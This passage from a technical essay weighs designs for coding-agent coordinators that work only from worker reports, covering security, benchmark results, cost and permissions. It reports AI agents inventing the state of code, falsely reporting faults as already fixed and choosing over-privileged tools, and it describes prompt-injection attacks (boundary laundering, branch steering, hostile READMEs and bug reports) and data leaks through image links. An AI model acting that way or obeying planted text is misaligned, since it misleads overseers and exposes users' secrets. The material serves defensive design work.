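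CaMeL does well on security but sometimes badly on usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that were run without an attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks.

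CaMeL lowers task success less with newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a test in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialists, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in every agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that the usual comparison lets the undefended agent take every consequential action freely, whereas real products make a person approve many of them. They instead counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%. This comparison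 is fairer if the web shop's owner would otherwise confirm every merge by hand.

The restriction probably hinders debugging more than office work. Costa and colleagues classify only about a fifth of the AgentDojo tasks as requiring the planner to choose its next action based on what it finds, while the logout investigation consists almost entirely of such choices. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, as a worker does with a README.

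### Three channels for the cookie report

The web shop can apply the main idea of CaMeL and FIDES without fully implementing either, by limiting what a worker's report may contain. Suppose the worker assigned to the login cookie has read the hostile README and now writes whatever the attacker wants.

| Channel | What the coordinator sees | What the attacker can influence | What the coordinator gives up |
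|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A 400-token account | Anything the coordinator is able to do | Nothing |
| Field with four allowed values | "Cookie", "session store", "recent change" or "unknown" | Which of four prepared steps comes next | The evidence, and any cause not on the list |
| Opaque reference | The name "report 7" | No decision by the coordinator, but possibly the next worker's actions | Every decision that depends on the finding |

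A 400-token report written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to 400 × log₂(100,000), or about 6,600 bits. That is more than enough for a planted instruction and an explanation that makes it look reasonable. Telling the worker to leave instructions out of its report doesn't help if the attacker controls what the worker writes.

If ordinary software rejects every value except the four allowed ones, a field carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so an attacker can't use it to send the coordinator a sentence. But the worker can still answer "session store" when the fault is in the cookie, and the coordinator then sends the next worker to the wrong files. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term *branch steering* for attacks in which false data pushes a legitimate plan down a path the attacker chose. Some of these attacks survived additional defences.

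The harm depends more on what the four options are than on the number of bits. If the options were "publish", "revise", "retest" and "ask the owner", the same two bits would be enough to release the attacker's change. Small fields also add up. Twelve reports with one such field each carry up to 24 bits, which can select any of 16.8 million sequences of steps, though the designer prepared every step.

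When the software uses an opaque reference, it stores the worker's report and gives the coordinator only the report's name. The coordinator can order another worker to repair the fault described in report 7, or have the software show the report to the owner. But it can't judge whether the finding is plausible, whether a second opinion is worth the money, or whether the fault is in the cookie at all. A coordinator that receives only references can do little more than follow a fixed procedure.

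A mixture seems most practical. The coordinator could receive the probable cause and the test status as fixed fields, while the full account is stored under a reference for the next worker or the owner to open. Approval to publish should not come from a report in any form. Iyer and Babu tested a defence that hides risky tools from an agent until the system has recorded an authorisation. It stopped the targeted attacks in their benchmark as long as only trusted software or the user could record an authorisation, but failed when planted text could forge one.

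### Planted text in the next brief

The next worker has to read report 7 to repair the fault. If the software pastes the report into the worker's brief, the attacker's words will look like an order from the coordinator. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering* and demonstrated it with three agents that each ran CaMeL. One was an orchestrator whose only tools were calls to the other two agents. It had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database made the notification agent also email the summary to an outside address.

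The orchestrator's plan was the same with and without the attack, because its planning model never saw the planted text. The model had written a brief with a placeholder for the summary, and the software filled it in. The notification agent treats its whole brief as trusted, so its planner read the attacker's instruction.

They also prove that this problem is general, assuming users can ask any agent to pass on a tool's result in a further call. An agent whose tool returns untrusted data can put that data into a subordinate's brief. If the agent has only a superior, the superior can receive the data and put it into a second brief to the same agent. So protecting each agent separately never guarantees that the whole team's plan is safe from untrusted data.

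Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every brief into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the team benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the stricter briefs lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by under one point for the two strongest models.

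The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, and splitting each agent into a planner and a quarantined reader provided most of the protection. In ordinary coding workers, one model both reads the library and runs the commands. Separating message from data in the web shop's briefs would stop the coordinator from passing on an attacker's order as its own, but the worker's model would still have to read the data while having access to tools.

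### Bug reports

Somebody has to tell the coordinator that customers are losing their sessions. If the shop feeds customer complaints straight into an issue tracker that the coordinator reads, an attacker can put hostile text in front of the coordinator by filing a complaint, without touching the code.

Kolluri and colleagues tested this route with GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Depending on the model, planted text diverted ordinary agents from their task in 14.6% to 29.2% of 48 cases in GitLab issues and 36.1% to 61.1% of 36 cases in Reddit posts. These figures include diversions in which the attacker's final aim failed. Prudentia used variables to hide everything that site users had written, and it blocked all the attacks. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

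However, those tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, which an agent can do without knowing what the post contains. A coordinator that plans a repair needs to know what went wrong. The shop could have a quarantined model turn each complaint into a few fixed fields, such as the page, the browser and the time of the logout. Alternatively, the owner could read the complaint and write the request. Copying the complaint into the request would undo the protection, as Willison warns, because the design treats everything the user enters as trusted.

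A designer who withholds the code because of prompt injection should also withhold the raw text of the issue tracker, since outsiders can usually write to the tracker more easily than to the repository. A coordinator that reads raw complaints but no code may be reading the riskier of the two sources.

### Secrets and confidential code

The restriction also helps keep secrets, which is a separate aim from keeping out hostile text. The web shop's repository may contain a key for its payment provider, and the owner may not want competitors to see the code that sets prices. The coordinator can't disclose what it never receives, even if an attacker controls it completely. This is the restriction's most reliable security benefit, and it matters because coordinators often write to the outside world through issue comments, release notes or published packages.

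The restriction also helps companies that don't want to send their code to a model provider. Willison notes that in CaMeL the planning model sees only the user's request, so a strong hosted model can plan while a smaller one on the user's own machine reads the private data. The web shop could likewise use a hosted model as its coordinator and run its workers locally. This keeps the pricing code in-house only if the workers don't quote it in their reports, and it requires local models good enough to repair the fault.

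The workers can still leak everything they read. A hijacked worker with network access can send the payment key out without involving the coordinator, or write it into a report that the coordinator copies into a public comment. Christodorescu and colleagues list eleven real cases, including secret leaks from the coding agent Devin and an attack on the code editor Cursor. They classify these two as failures of least privilege and of control over where information flows.

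A report can leak data even when the coordinator holds only an opaque reference to it. Willison points out that an image link can carry stolen data in its address, and the data leaves as soon as the user's screen loads the image. If the web shop's software displays report 7 to the owner with its images, a hijacked worker can use such a link to send out the key. The software should show these reports as plain text or load images only from approved addresses.

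Labels can enforce secrecy as well as trust. In FIDES, a document's label can list its permitted readers, and a text derived from two documents may go only to people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the pricing code and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the sales figures, a report that uses both may go only to Ben and Carla. But FIDES doesn't track what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If a coordinator opens a public ticket only when the payment key is out of date, even a blank ticket reveals that the key is out of date.

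Garby and colleagues found similar gaps in CaMeL. When a change to a variable depends on a secret, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change takes place. If it doesn't, the variable stays unmarked, though its unchanged value also reveals information about the secret. CaMeL also retries a plan after a failure, and whether a policy blocked the plan can reveal one bit about a secret. Since nothing tracks the retries, an attacker can repeat this until they have the whole secret. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language with machine-checked proofs about information flow. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

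A simpler protection is to use different processes for reading private data and for sending it out. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon system for running agents, follows this rule. A step that can read private source code gets no network connection, and neither does any later step of the same plan. A coordinator that publishes but never sees code fits the rule well, provided that no code or keys reach it in reports. The workers fit it only if they work offline, so the web shop would have to download the cookie library and everything else they need before they open the code.

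## Deciding whether the restriction pays

A coordinator without source access sends more messages than one that can read the code, and it plans from its workers' reports. A designer who wants the restriction for a cleaner context or for security still needs to know whether the team finishes as many jobs as a simpler setup, and what it costs. The closest thing to a direct test is ManagerWorker, the pipeline Rui Liu built for *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* in March 2026.

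### How ManagerWorker divides a repair

Ordinary program code moves the manager (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the worker (GPT-5-mini) from phase to phase and limits the number of rounds.

The manager first reads the issue and writes two or three exploration tasks, such as finding a certain method and reporting its signature. Workers carry out these tasks in parallel and return plain-language summaries. The manager can then order more exploration, up to three rounds in all, or write a plan that names the cause, the files to change, the exact changes and what to leave alone. After the third round, the manager must write a plan no matter how unsure it is.

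A worker then implements the plan. The manager reviews the patch and approves it or asks for a revision, again for at most three rounds. If no attempt produces a valid patch, the pipeline submits the best partial result or nothing. The limits matter because in one early run the manager wrote 317 exploration tasks for a single issue and crashed the system.

For the web shop's random logouts, the first tasks might be to list the places that create a session and to report when the servers delete old sessions. If the reports suggest the login cookie is the cause, the manager can use the second round to investigate it. It can't follow up sooner, because it learns nothing until the reports arrive.

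### Results on 200 issues

Liu took 200 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues from public Python projects. An issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the project's tests. Liu estimated the token counts per issue.

| Configuration | Issues resolved | Strong-model tokens | Weak-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker, all phases | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
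| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong manager that only reviews | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak manager, weak worker, all phases | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 | 75,000 |

The manager probably helps the weak worker. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the gain is 2 to 21 percentage points. The same calculation comparing the pipeline with the strong model alone gives an interval from 8 points worse to 12 points better.

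Even the four-issue lead over the strong model may come from tuning. Liu compared different styles of brief on a subset of 50 issues and adopted the one that scored best. On those 50, the pipeline beat the strong model 32 to 29. If they belong to the 200, as they seem to, the pipeline led only 92 to 91 on the remaining 150, and its lead over the weak model working alone shrinks from 11.5 points to about 9.

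Liu found that reviewing alone added only 2 points and concludes that a manager is valuable because it directs the work. The totals support this, though the comparison isn't very clean because Liu improved the review-only pipeline twice during the run. That pipeline resolved 53%, 59% and 63% of the first three batches, then 36% of the last and hardest one. Liu contrasts this drop with the full pipeline's slip from 64% to 62%, but those are running totals, which understate a late decline. The full pipeline led by 8 points over the first hundred issues (64% against 56%) and by 9 or 10 over the second hundred (60% against 51%), so direction seems to have helped about as much on the easier half as on the harder one.

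Liu also concludes from the weak manager's results that this structure hurts when the manager is no more capable than the worker. But the weak model alone resolved 22 of the same 50 issues, a difference of one issue, and two identical runs of an earlier version also differed by one issue out of only ten. A safer conclusion is that the weak manager brought no visible benefit while using five times as many tokens. Planning by weak models can still help. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* compared agents with and without planning and found that planning raised the weaker model's success rate. For stronger models, it mainly lowered costs, with a small loss of success.

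### Strict and loose briefs

Of the 50 issues, the pipeline resolved 26 (52%) when every brief required the worker to follow the plan exactly, and 27 (54%) when every brief left the implementation to the worker's judgment. It resolved 32 (64%) when the worker had freedom on its first attempt and received strict corrections after that.

Strict briefs produced eight empty patches and six that crashed the test software. The mixed style produced no empty patches and two that crashed it. Among the patches that could run, strict briefs had the highest share correct, at 26 of 36 (72%), against 32 of 48 for the mixed style (67%) and 27 of 44 for loose briefs (61%). These groups contain different issues, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the mixed style seems to have come out ahead mostly because the worker produced a usable patch more often.

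This fits Liu's explanation that a worker under strict orders can't adapt when the manager is wrong about the code, while a worker with too much freedom drifts into unrelated changes. A manager that has never opened the file is especially likely to be wrong about it on the first attempt. But the mixed and loose styles differ by five issues out of 50, and Liu describes comparisons of this size as directional.

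### The planning gap

The *planning gap* is what a coordinator leaves out of its plan because no report mentioned it. Liu's example is an issue in astropy, an astronomy library. The fix needed a parameter called `start_line`, but no exploration report had mentioned it, so the plan didn't include it. In one run the worker found during implementation that the parameter was needed and added it, but in an identical run the worker did not, and the issue stayed unresolved.

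The example comes from version 5 of the pipeline, but elsewhere the paper says the manager in version 5 could still open the repository. If both statements are right, the manager missed the parameter even though it could have checked the code. The example would then show that planning from reports is risky, but not that read access would have removed the risk.

More rounds of exploration help only if the coordinator knows what to ask. Suppose the web shop's coordinator asks where the login page sets its cookie, and a worker correctly names one file. The checkout page sets a cookie with the same name and a shorter lifetime, but the coordinator didn't ask about that page. An agent that searched the repository for the cookie's name would see both places at once, even if it expected only one.

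Adding workers doesn't solve this either. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests coordinators' plans in simulation, found that good orchestration depends more on preserving information between dependent tasks than on the number of agents.

A better remedy is to let workers interrupt. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, POrchestra, in which a worker can pause at any point and send the coordinator its status, a request and supporting evidence. The coordinator can then change the task, the background information, the tools or the step limit, and the worker continues with its history intact. When the researchers took tools away from workers mid-task, the system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

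A missing tool is easy to notice, though. The worker that fixes the web shop's login page may never open the checkout page, and would then have no reason to interrupt.

### What the missing access contributed

None of the five configurations in the main experiment has a manager that can open files, so the 62% result isn't evidence that withholding access helped. Liu compared managers with and without access only during development, on five issues. Versions with repository access each resolved zero or one, a text-only version resolved two, and a text-only version with repeated exploration resolved three.

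One more issue out of five is no evidence of a general effect. Liu's description of how the managers failed is more useful. A manager with access to the files tended to open one, compare it with what it had learned in training, and report that the fix was already there. Without access, it had to delegate to workers.

The SWE-bench issues come from public projects, so a model may well have seen the repaired code in training. The web shop's code is private, so its coordinator has no repaired version to recall and will probably make this error less often. Removing access didn't eliminate the underlying behavior either. In another variant, a manager that knew it couldn't read files asked the user to approve read access, or invented the state of the code.

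Since the manager also reviewed patches, the experiment doesn't test reports-only coordination at all.

### The price of a weak token

The case for ManagerWorker depends on cheap workers. If a strong-model token costs *p* and a weak-model token costs *q*, the strong model alone costs 30,000*p* per issue and the pipeline costs 6,600*p* + 60,000*q*. The pipeline is cheaper only if

*q/p* < (30,000 − 6,600) / 60,000 = 0.39

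so a weak token has to cost less than 39% of a strong one. At equal prices the pipeline costs 2.2 times as much as the single agent. With worker tokens at a tenth of the price, it costs 42% as much. Liu used GPT-5-mini on a free tier, which brings the figure down to 22%.

The 39% threshold isn't precise, because Liu estimated the token counts from typical prompts and sessions instead of taking them from bills. If the workers used 90,000 tokens per issue, the threshold would fall to 26%. Caching could lower the threshold further, because it mainly benefits a single agent's long, growing prompt. If caching halved the average price of the single agent's tokens and changed nothing else, the threshold would be 14%.

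The weak model alone resolved half the issues, using 15,000 tokens per issue. At a tenth of the strong model's price, that is an eighth of the pipeline's cost. Each additional issue the pipeline resolved cost the equivalent of 97,000 strong-model tokens, compared with 300,000 for each additional issue the strong model resolved on its own. A manager can therefore be a fairly cheap way to improve on a weak worker, if the additional repairs are worth that much.

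A planner that doesn't raise the success rate only adds cost. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) tested a planner that also chose the model size for each step. This setup was no more accurate than using small models throughout, and it cost $0.0073 more.

These calculations leave out time. ManagerWorker needs three to seven manager calls and four to twelve worker sessions per issue, and many of them can't start until an earlier one finishes.

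### Coordinated teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. In the centrally coordinated teams, an orchestrator directed three subagents. The researchers varied how the agents coordinated but not what the orchestrator could read.

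On SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of GitHub issues, central coordination lowered the average success rate from 52.2% to 50.6%, a relative loss of 3.1%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate fell from 34.4% to 27.8%, a relative loss of 19.2%. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, so any one model's score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The averages over eight models are more reliable.

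Central coordination had much larger effects on other tasks. It raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis and lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% in a Minecraft crafting test. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the work splits up. Three agents can research a company's filings, news and operations separately, but each crafting step depends on the one before. Fixing the web shop's logout fault may involve both kinds of work. Workers can check the cookie, the session store and the recent changes in parallel, but the repair may be a sequence of dependent edits that one agent should make.

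The difference in budgets explains part of the contrast with ManagerWorker. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total allowance, so a team's messages used up capacity that a single agent could spend on the problem. ManagerWorker used about 67,000 tokens per issue, compared with the single agent's 30,000. Given both results, a team may keep up with a strong single agent on coding if it is allowed more tokens.

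Kim and colleagues also suggest as a rule of thumb that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. It comes from a regression term that describes how the benefit of adding agents changes with the single agent's score. This term is significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after accounting for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The term that stays significant shows only that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. Terminal-Bench doesn't fit the rule either, since single agents scored below 45% there and central coordination still made results worse.

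The same study gives a reason to doubt that the strong model should be the coordinator. In a small test on web research, GPT-5 directing the much weaker GPT-5-nano got 19% of answers right, and GPT-5-nano directing GPT-5 got 21%. The Claude and Gemini pairings also did better with the stronger model as the worker. These results are compatible with Liu's, because Liu tested whether a strong manager improves on a weak worker alone, while Kim and colleagues compared mixed teams only with teams of only strong models. But if the web shop can afford the strong model for just one role, it shouldn't assume that coordinator is the best role for it.

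Two studies from 2026 come closer to the restriction, because their coordinators have no tools for interacting with the environment. The coordinator in *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can only delegate a task or finish the job. For each task, it writes the instructions and selects the background information, tools and model. Feng and colleagues later reran AOrchestra alongside their own POrchestra. Both groups used Gemini-3-Flash as the coordinator and compared the agent teams with Mini-SWE, a simple single agent. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved on the first attempt.

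| Study | Worker model | Mini-SWE alone | AOrchestra | POrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 56 | 82 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 76 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 70 | – |
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 | 65 | 71 |
| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 71 | 79 |

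AOrchestra's advantage with Gemini-3-Flash shrank from 26 points to one in the second study. Mini-SWE's score rose by 19 points with Gemini-3-Flash and fell by 14 with DeepSeek-V3.2, although the agent and models have the same names in both studies. Differences in setup, or in which issues each group sampled, evidently changed the scores by more than the one to six points by which POrchestra beat Mini-SWE.

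Retrying also closes most of the gap. Ruan and colleagues gave each system three attempts at their 100 issues. With Gemini-3-Flash, Mini-SWE resolved 85 at least once and AOrchestra resolved 86. A web shop with good tests could run a single agent up to three times and keep the first patch that passes.

These results make it hard to argue either that denying a coordinator direct access to code severely harms a coding team or that it reliably helps. The coordinators may still have seen code, because workers in both systems can return files or tool outputs as evidence.

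The effect on cost also varied. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, AOrchestra with Gemini-3-Flash answered 80% correctly at $0.79 per question, while a single agent answered 49% correctly at $0.07. On GAIA2, which simulates an assistant's apps in a changing environment, POrchestra cost 36% less per task than a single agent and succeeded more often (55.5% against 44.5%). Feng and colleagues attribute the saving partly to giving each worker only the tools and context it needs, while the single agent had all of them.

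Larger teams are seldom more efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that building applications took the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. By their formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns.

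### A coordinator that reads but cannot write

A coordinator with read-only access can't start implementing changes itself, but it can still fill its context with source code, and it loses the protection against hostile files and leaked secrets that comes from not reading the code.

In return, the coordinator can close part of the planning gap directly. A search for the cookie's name might return 200 tokens of matching lines and reveal the checkout page. A brief and a report would take about 700 tokens and might not mention the page. The coordinator can still delegate longer reading.

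The only result against this arrangement is the five-issue test, in which managers with repository access declared that faults were already fixed. The web shop could guard against that error fairly easily by requiring a worker to try to reproduce the fault before the coordinator closes a job as "already fixed". Nobody has compared a read-only coordinator under this rule with one that sees only reports on a large set of coding tasks. Unless there is a security reason to restrict access, giving the coordinator a chance to find unreported details seems more useful than preventing a mistake that a simple rule can catch.

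### Scheduling by ordinary code

A team may not need a model to hand out tasks. Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, part of the documentation for an open tool that runs coding agents, describes a coordinator written as an ordinary Python program. It repeatedly fetches the open tasks, groups them by role, picks the highest-priority batch for each role that needs agents, and starts a short-lived agent for each batch. It also checks for crashes and retries stalled tasks. Given the same queue and the same agent states, it always makes the same decision, so developers can test it like any other program.

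Bernstein's developers moved to this design after an earlier system used a model as manager. Twelve named agents completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but only about three of them did real work. The manager repeatedly went idle, which left the other agents without assignments. This is a good illustration of what can go wrong, but it's poor evidence of how often that happens, because the documentation labels it an anecdote from a personal sprint and gives no raw data.

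A scheduler written in ordinary code uses no tokens, has no context to fill, and can't be manipulated by planted text. But it replaces the coordinator only in assigning tasks, not in planning them, so it can't detect that a plan is wrong. If a worker finds that the logouts come from the session store and not from the cookie, somebody else has to add the new tasks. Bernstein can use a model to split a goal into tasks at the start, and whoever designs that step has to decide again whether the model may read the code.

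Lwin and Kumar (2026) provide better evidence on this choice in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had three models translate old COBOL programs into Python under two setups with the same prompts and tools. In one, fixed code applied the changes, validated them and ran the tests in a set order. In the other, the model chose the next step and decided when to stop.

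The fixed order used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Its translations gave the right output on 96.1% to 96.9% of tests, depending on the model, against 95.8% to 96.4% when the model was in control. Lwin and Kumar conclude that a fixed order doesn't reduce quality. However, the share of runs that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points lower with the fixed order, across all three models. The second measure matters more to a company that needs complete programs. Such a company could use some of the saved tokens to rerun the failed translations, since the tests identify them.

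Designers can also mix the two. ManagerWorker leaves phase changes and round limits to code, and Liu believes this is one reason the full pipeline beat the review-only version. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having conventional software handle access control, retrieve context and carry out every action, while a model selects the next step and does the inference.

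### Conditions for each arrangement

| Arrangement | Task size | Difficulty | Model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with full access | Fits comfortably in one context window | Each step depends on what the last one revealed | None needed; suits a strong model the owner can afford throughout |
| Read-only coordinator | Several areas that workers can investigate in parallel | Unknown cause, where an unreported detail could spoil the plan | A strong planner helps, but cost doesn't depend on a gap alone |
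| Reports-only coordinator | A long series of fairly separate tasks | Workers can state their findings briefly, and tests can check the result | Strong coordinator, with worker tokens well below 39% of its price |
| Scheduling code | Many similar tasks | Steps known in advance | None needed |

One agent with full access is the sensible default for a coding job of ordinary size. It is the simplest to set up, and the teams of agents in these studies rarely beat it by much on coding. It suits corrections to a single page of the web shop and faults that take many cycles of guessing and testing. Of Liu's 50 issues, the one that only the single agent resolved needed many such cycles. The four that only the pipeline resolved tended to need systematic exploration of several files.

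A good reason to add a coordinator is that the single agent keeps stopping too early. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared single agents with orchestrated ones on data analysis. Models that tended to answer prematurely carried out only 13% of the expected steps on their own, and orchestration raised their score for following those steps by 27.7 points. The score measures process, so the answers didn't necessarily improve by as much.

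If the web shop adds a coordinator to investigate the logouts, it should probably start with one that can read source code. A coordinator limited to reports makes more sense when the shop has a security reason for the restriction, or when the job is long enough that reading code would fill the coordinator's context. The price condition matters less in the security case, because the owner is paying for protection. A large capability gap between the two models helps with cost but makes the reports less trustworthy, since the stronger model receives only what the weaker one includes in them.

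Scheduling code suits a job such as replacing an outdated function in 120 files, where the same brief fits every file and the tests show which replacements failed. It suits the logout fault only after somebody has found the cause.

The shop could also test two arrangements on its own closed bug reports. If each arrangement gets 30 old faults and fixes around 60% of them, chance alone can produce a difference of about 25 points. Running both on the same 30 faults would reduce that difference somewhat. A trial this small can show that a restricted coordinator fails badly on the shop's code, but it can't detect a loss of two or three points.

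## Setting permissions that hold

If the web shop's owner wants a coordinator that works only from reports, somebody has to configure the software to keep it that way. A sensible order for the work is:

1. List what the coordinator has to do.
2. Grant it only the tools for those jobs.
3. Close the indirect routes to the files.
4. Limit what workers may do on its behalf.
5. Test the result.

### Instructed and enforced restrictions

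Telling the coordinator never to open source files would be simpler than setting permissions, but the coordinator might not follow the instruction. According to Anthropic, instructions in Claude Code shape what the model attempts, while permission rules determine what the software allows.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a prompt can't replace an enforced limit. A model follows its prompt only with some probability, nobody can verify that it will do so for every hostile input, and a prompt leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse a call. The paper still considers training and instructions valuable as a first filter, because they leave the software fewer calls to refuse.

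Denying an agent permission to edit files doesn't stop it from reading them. Maestria's *@orchestrator*, the documentation for a coordinating agent, lists six rules and attributes their enforcement to the agent's permissions. Those permissions deny editing, deny shell commands other than git, and allow all delegation. They support the rule against changing files, but they can't enforce the rule to delegate only to seven named specialists or the rule to set a limit on rounds before starting a loop. They also include no rule about reading, and git can display source code, so a designer who copied this configuration would get a coordinator that doesn't edit code but can still see it.

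### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

A softer option is to leave the powerful tools in place and trust the coordinator to use them only when it has to. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents behave this way in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They built 544 simulated tasks, each of which could be completed with any of six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task required. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could file the normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database.

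Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary errors in the weaker tools made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A coordinator that keeps a file reader for emergencies may likewise use it before trying other options when a worker's task fails.

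General safety training didn't reliably help. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which it used more privilege than it needed rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing agents to prefer the weakest sufficient tool did help, though less after tools had failed. Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models specifically to stay with the weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of excess privilege use fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

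In October 2026 Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried something cheaper on the same 544 tasks. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". They tested eight models with the labels, with a least-privilege instruction, with both and with neither. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

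| Added to the prompt | Stronger tool while a weaker one was untried | Stronger tool after trying all weaker ones | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the model's use of a stronger tool. It tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each, and then used the stronger one, although every weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt. Combining the labels with the instruction to retry worked best for this model. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege didn't reduce early use of stronger tools in any of the eight models, so the content of the privilege labels mattered.

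This also weakens the earlier result from training. Yang and colleagues counted only cases where an agent used a stronger tool before trying a weaker one, and their training accepted escalation after enough attempts with weaker tools. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents delaying escalation.

Even with both remedies, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool in 39.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 2.0% with the instruction, and newer models may do better. But the web shop's coordinator doesn't need the file reader, so there is no reason to accept even a low rate of use. Labels and instructions are more useful for the powerful tools it has to keep, such as the one that publishes a release. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend labels as a complement to enforcement.

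### The coordinator's jobs and tools

For the logout fault, the coordinator has to take the owner's request, keep the list of tasks, start and message workers, receive their reports, ask the owner questions and publish the finished release. None of these jobs requires a file reader, a search tool, an editor or a shell.

Choosing the tools is only part of the configuration, because a single tool can still do too much. Surapani and colleagues define least privilege at five levels: which tools are visible, whether the current step requires the call, what arguments the call may have, how much data comes back, and how much authority a subagent receives. For the web shop's coordinator, the settings might look like this:

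| Level | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Task list, starting and messaging workers, questions to the owner, publishing | File reader, search, editor, shell, general connectors to other services |
| Each call | Starting a worker for an open task; publishing a release the owner has confirmed | Publishing while the investigation is still open |
| Arguments | The worker types "investigate", "repair" and "test"; this shop's repository; the confirmed version number | Any other worker type, repository or version |
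| Data returned | Probable cause, test status, names of files, a short account | Whole files, diffs, raw logs, keys |
| Delegation | Reading for one task; changes only in the directories the task concerns | Publishing, starting more workers, reading the payment key |

The visible tools are the easiest to control. An *allowlist* names the tools an agent may use, and a *deny list* names those it may not. The allowlist is safer for a coordinator because a tool that the vendor adds later stays unavailable until somebody grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise recommended denying access by default in 1975.

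In Claude Code, the `tools` field in an agent's definition is an allowlist and `disallowedTools` is a deny list. A user can start a whole session as such an agent, and the web shop would run its coordinator this way. Some details of the definition can undo the restrictions. Turning on an agent's persistent memory automatically gives it tools to read, write and edit files. Claude Code ignores misspelled fields without reporting an error, so misspelling `disallowedTools` can leave every tool available. It also ignores a list of permitted worker types if the coordinator runs as a subagent instead of as the main session.

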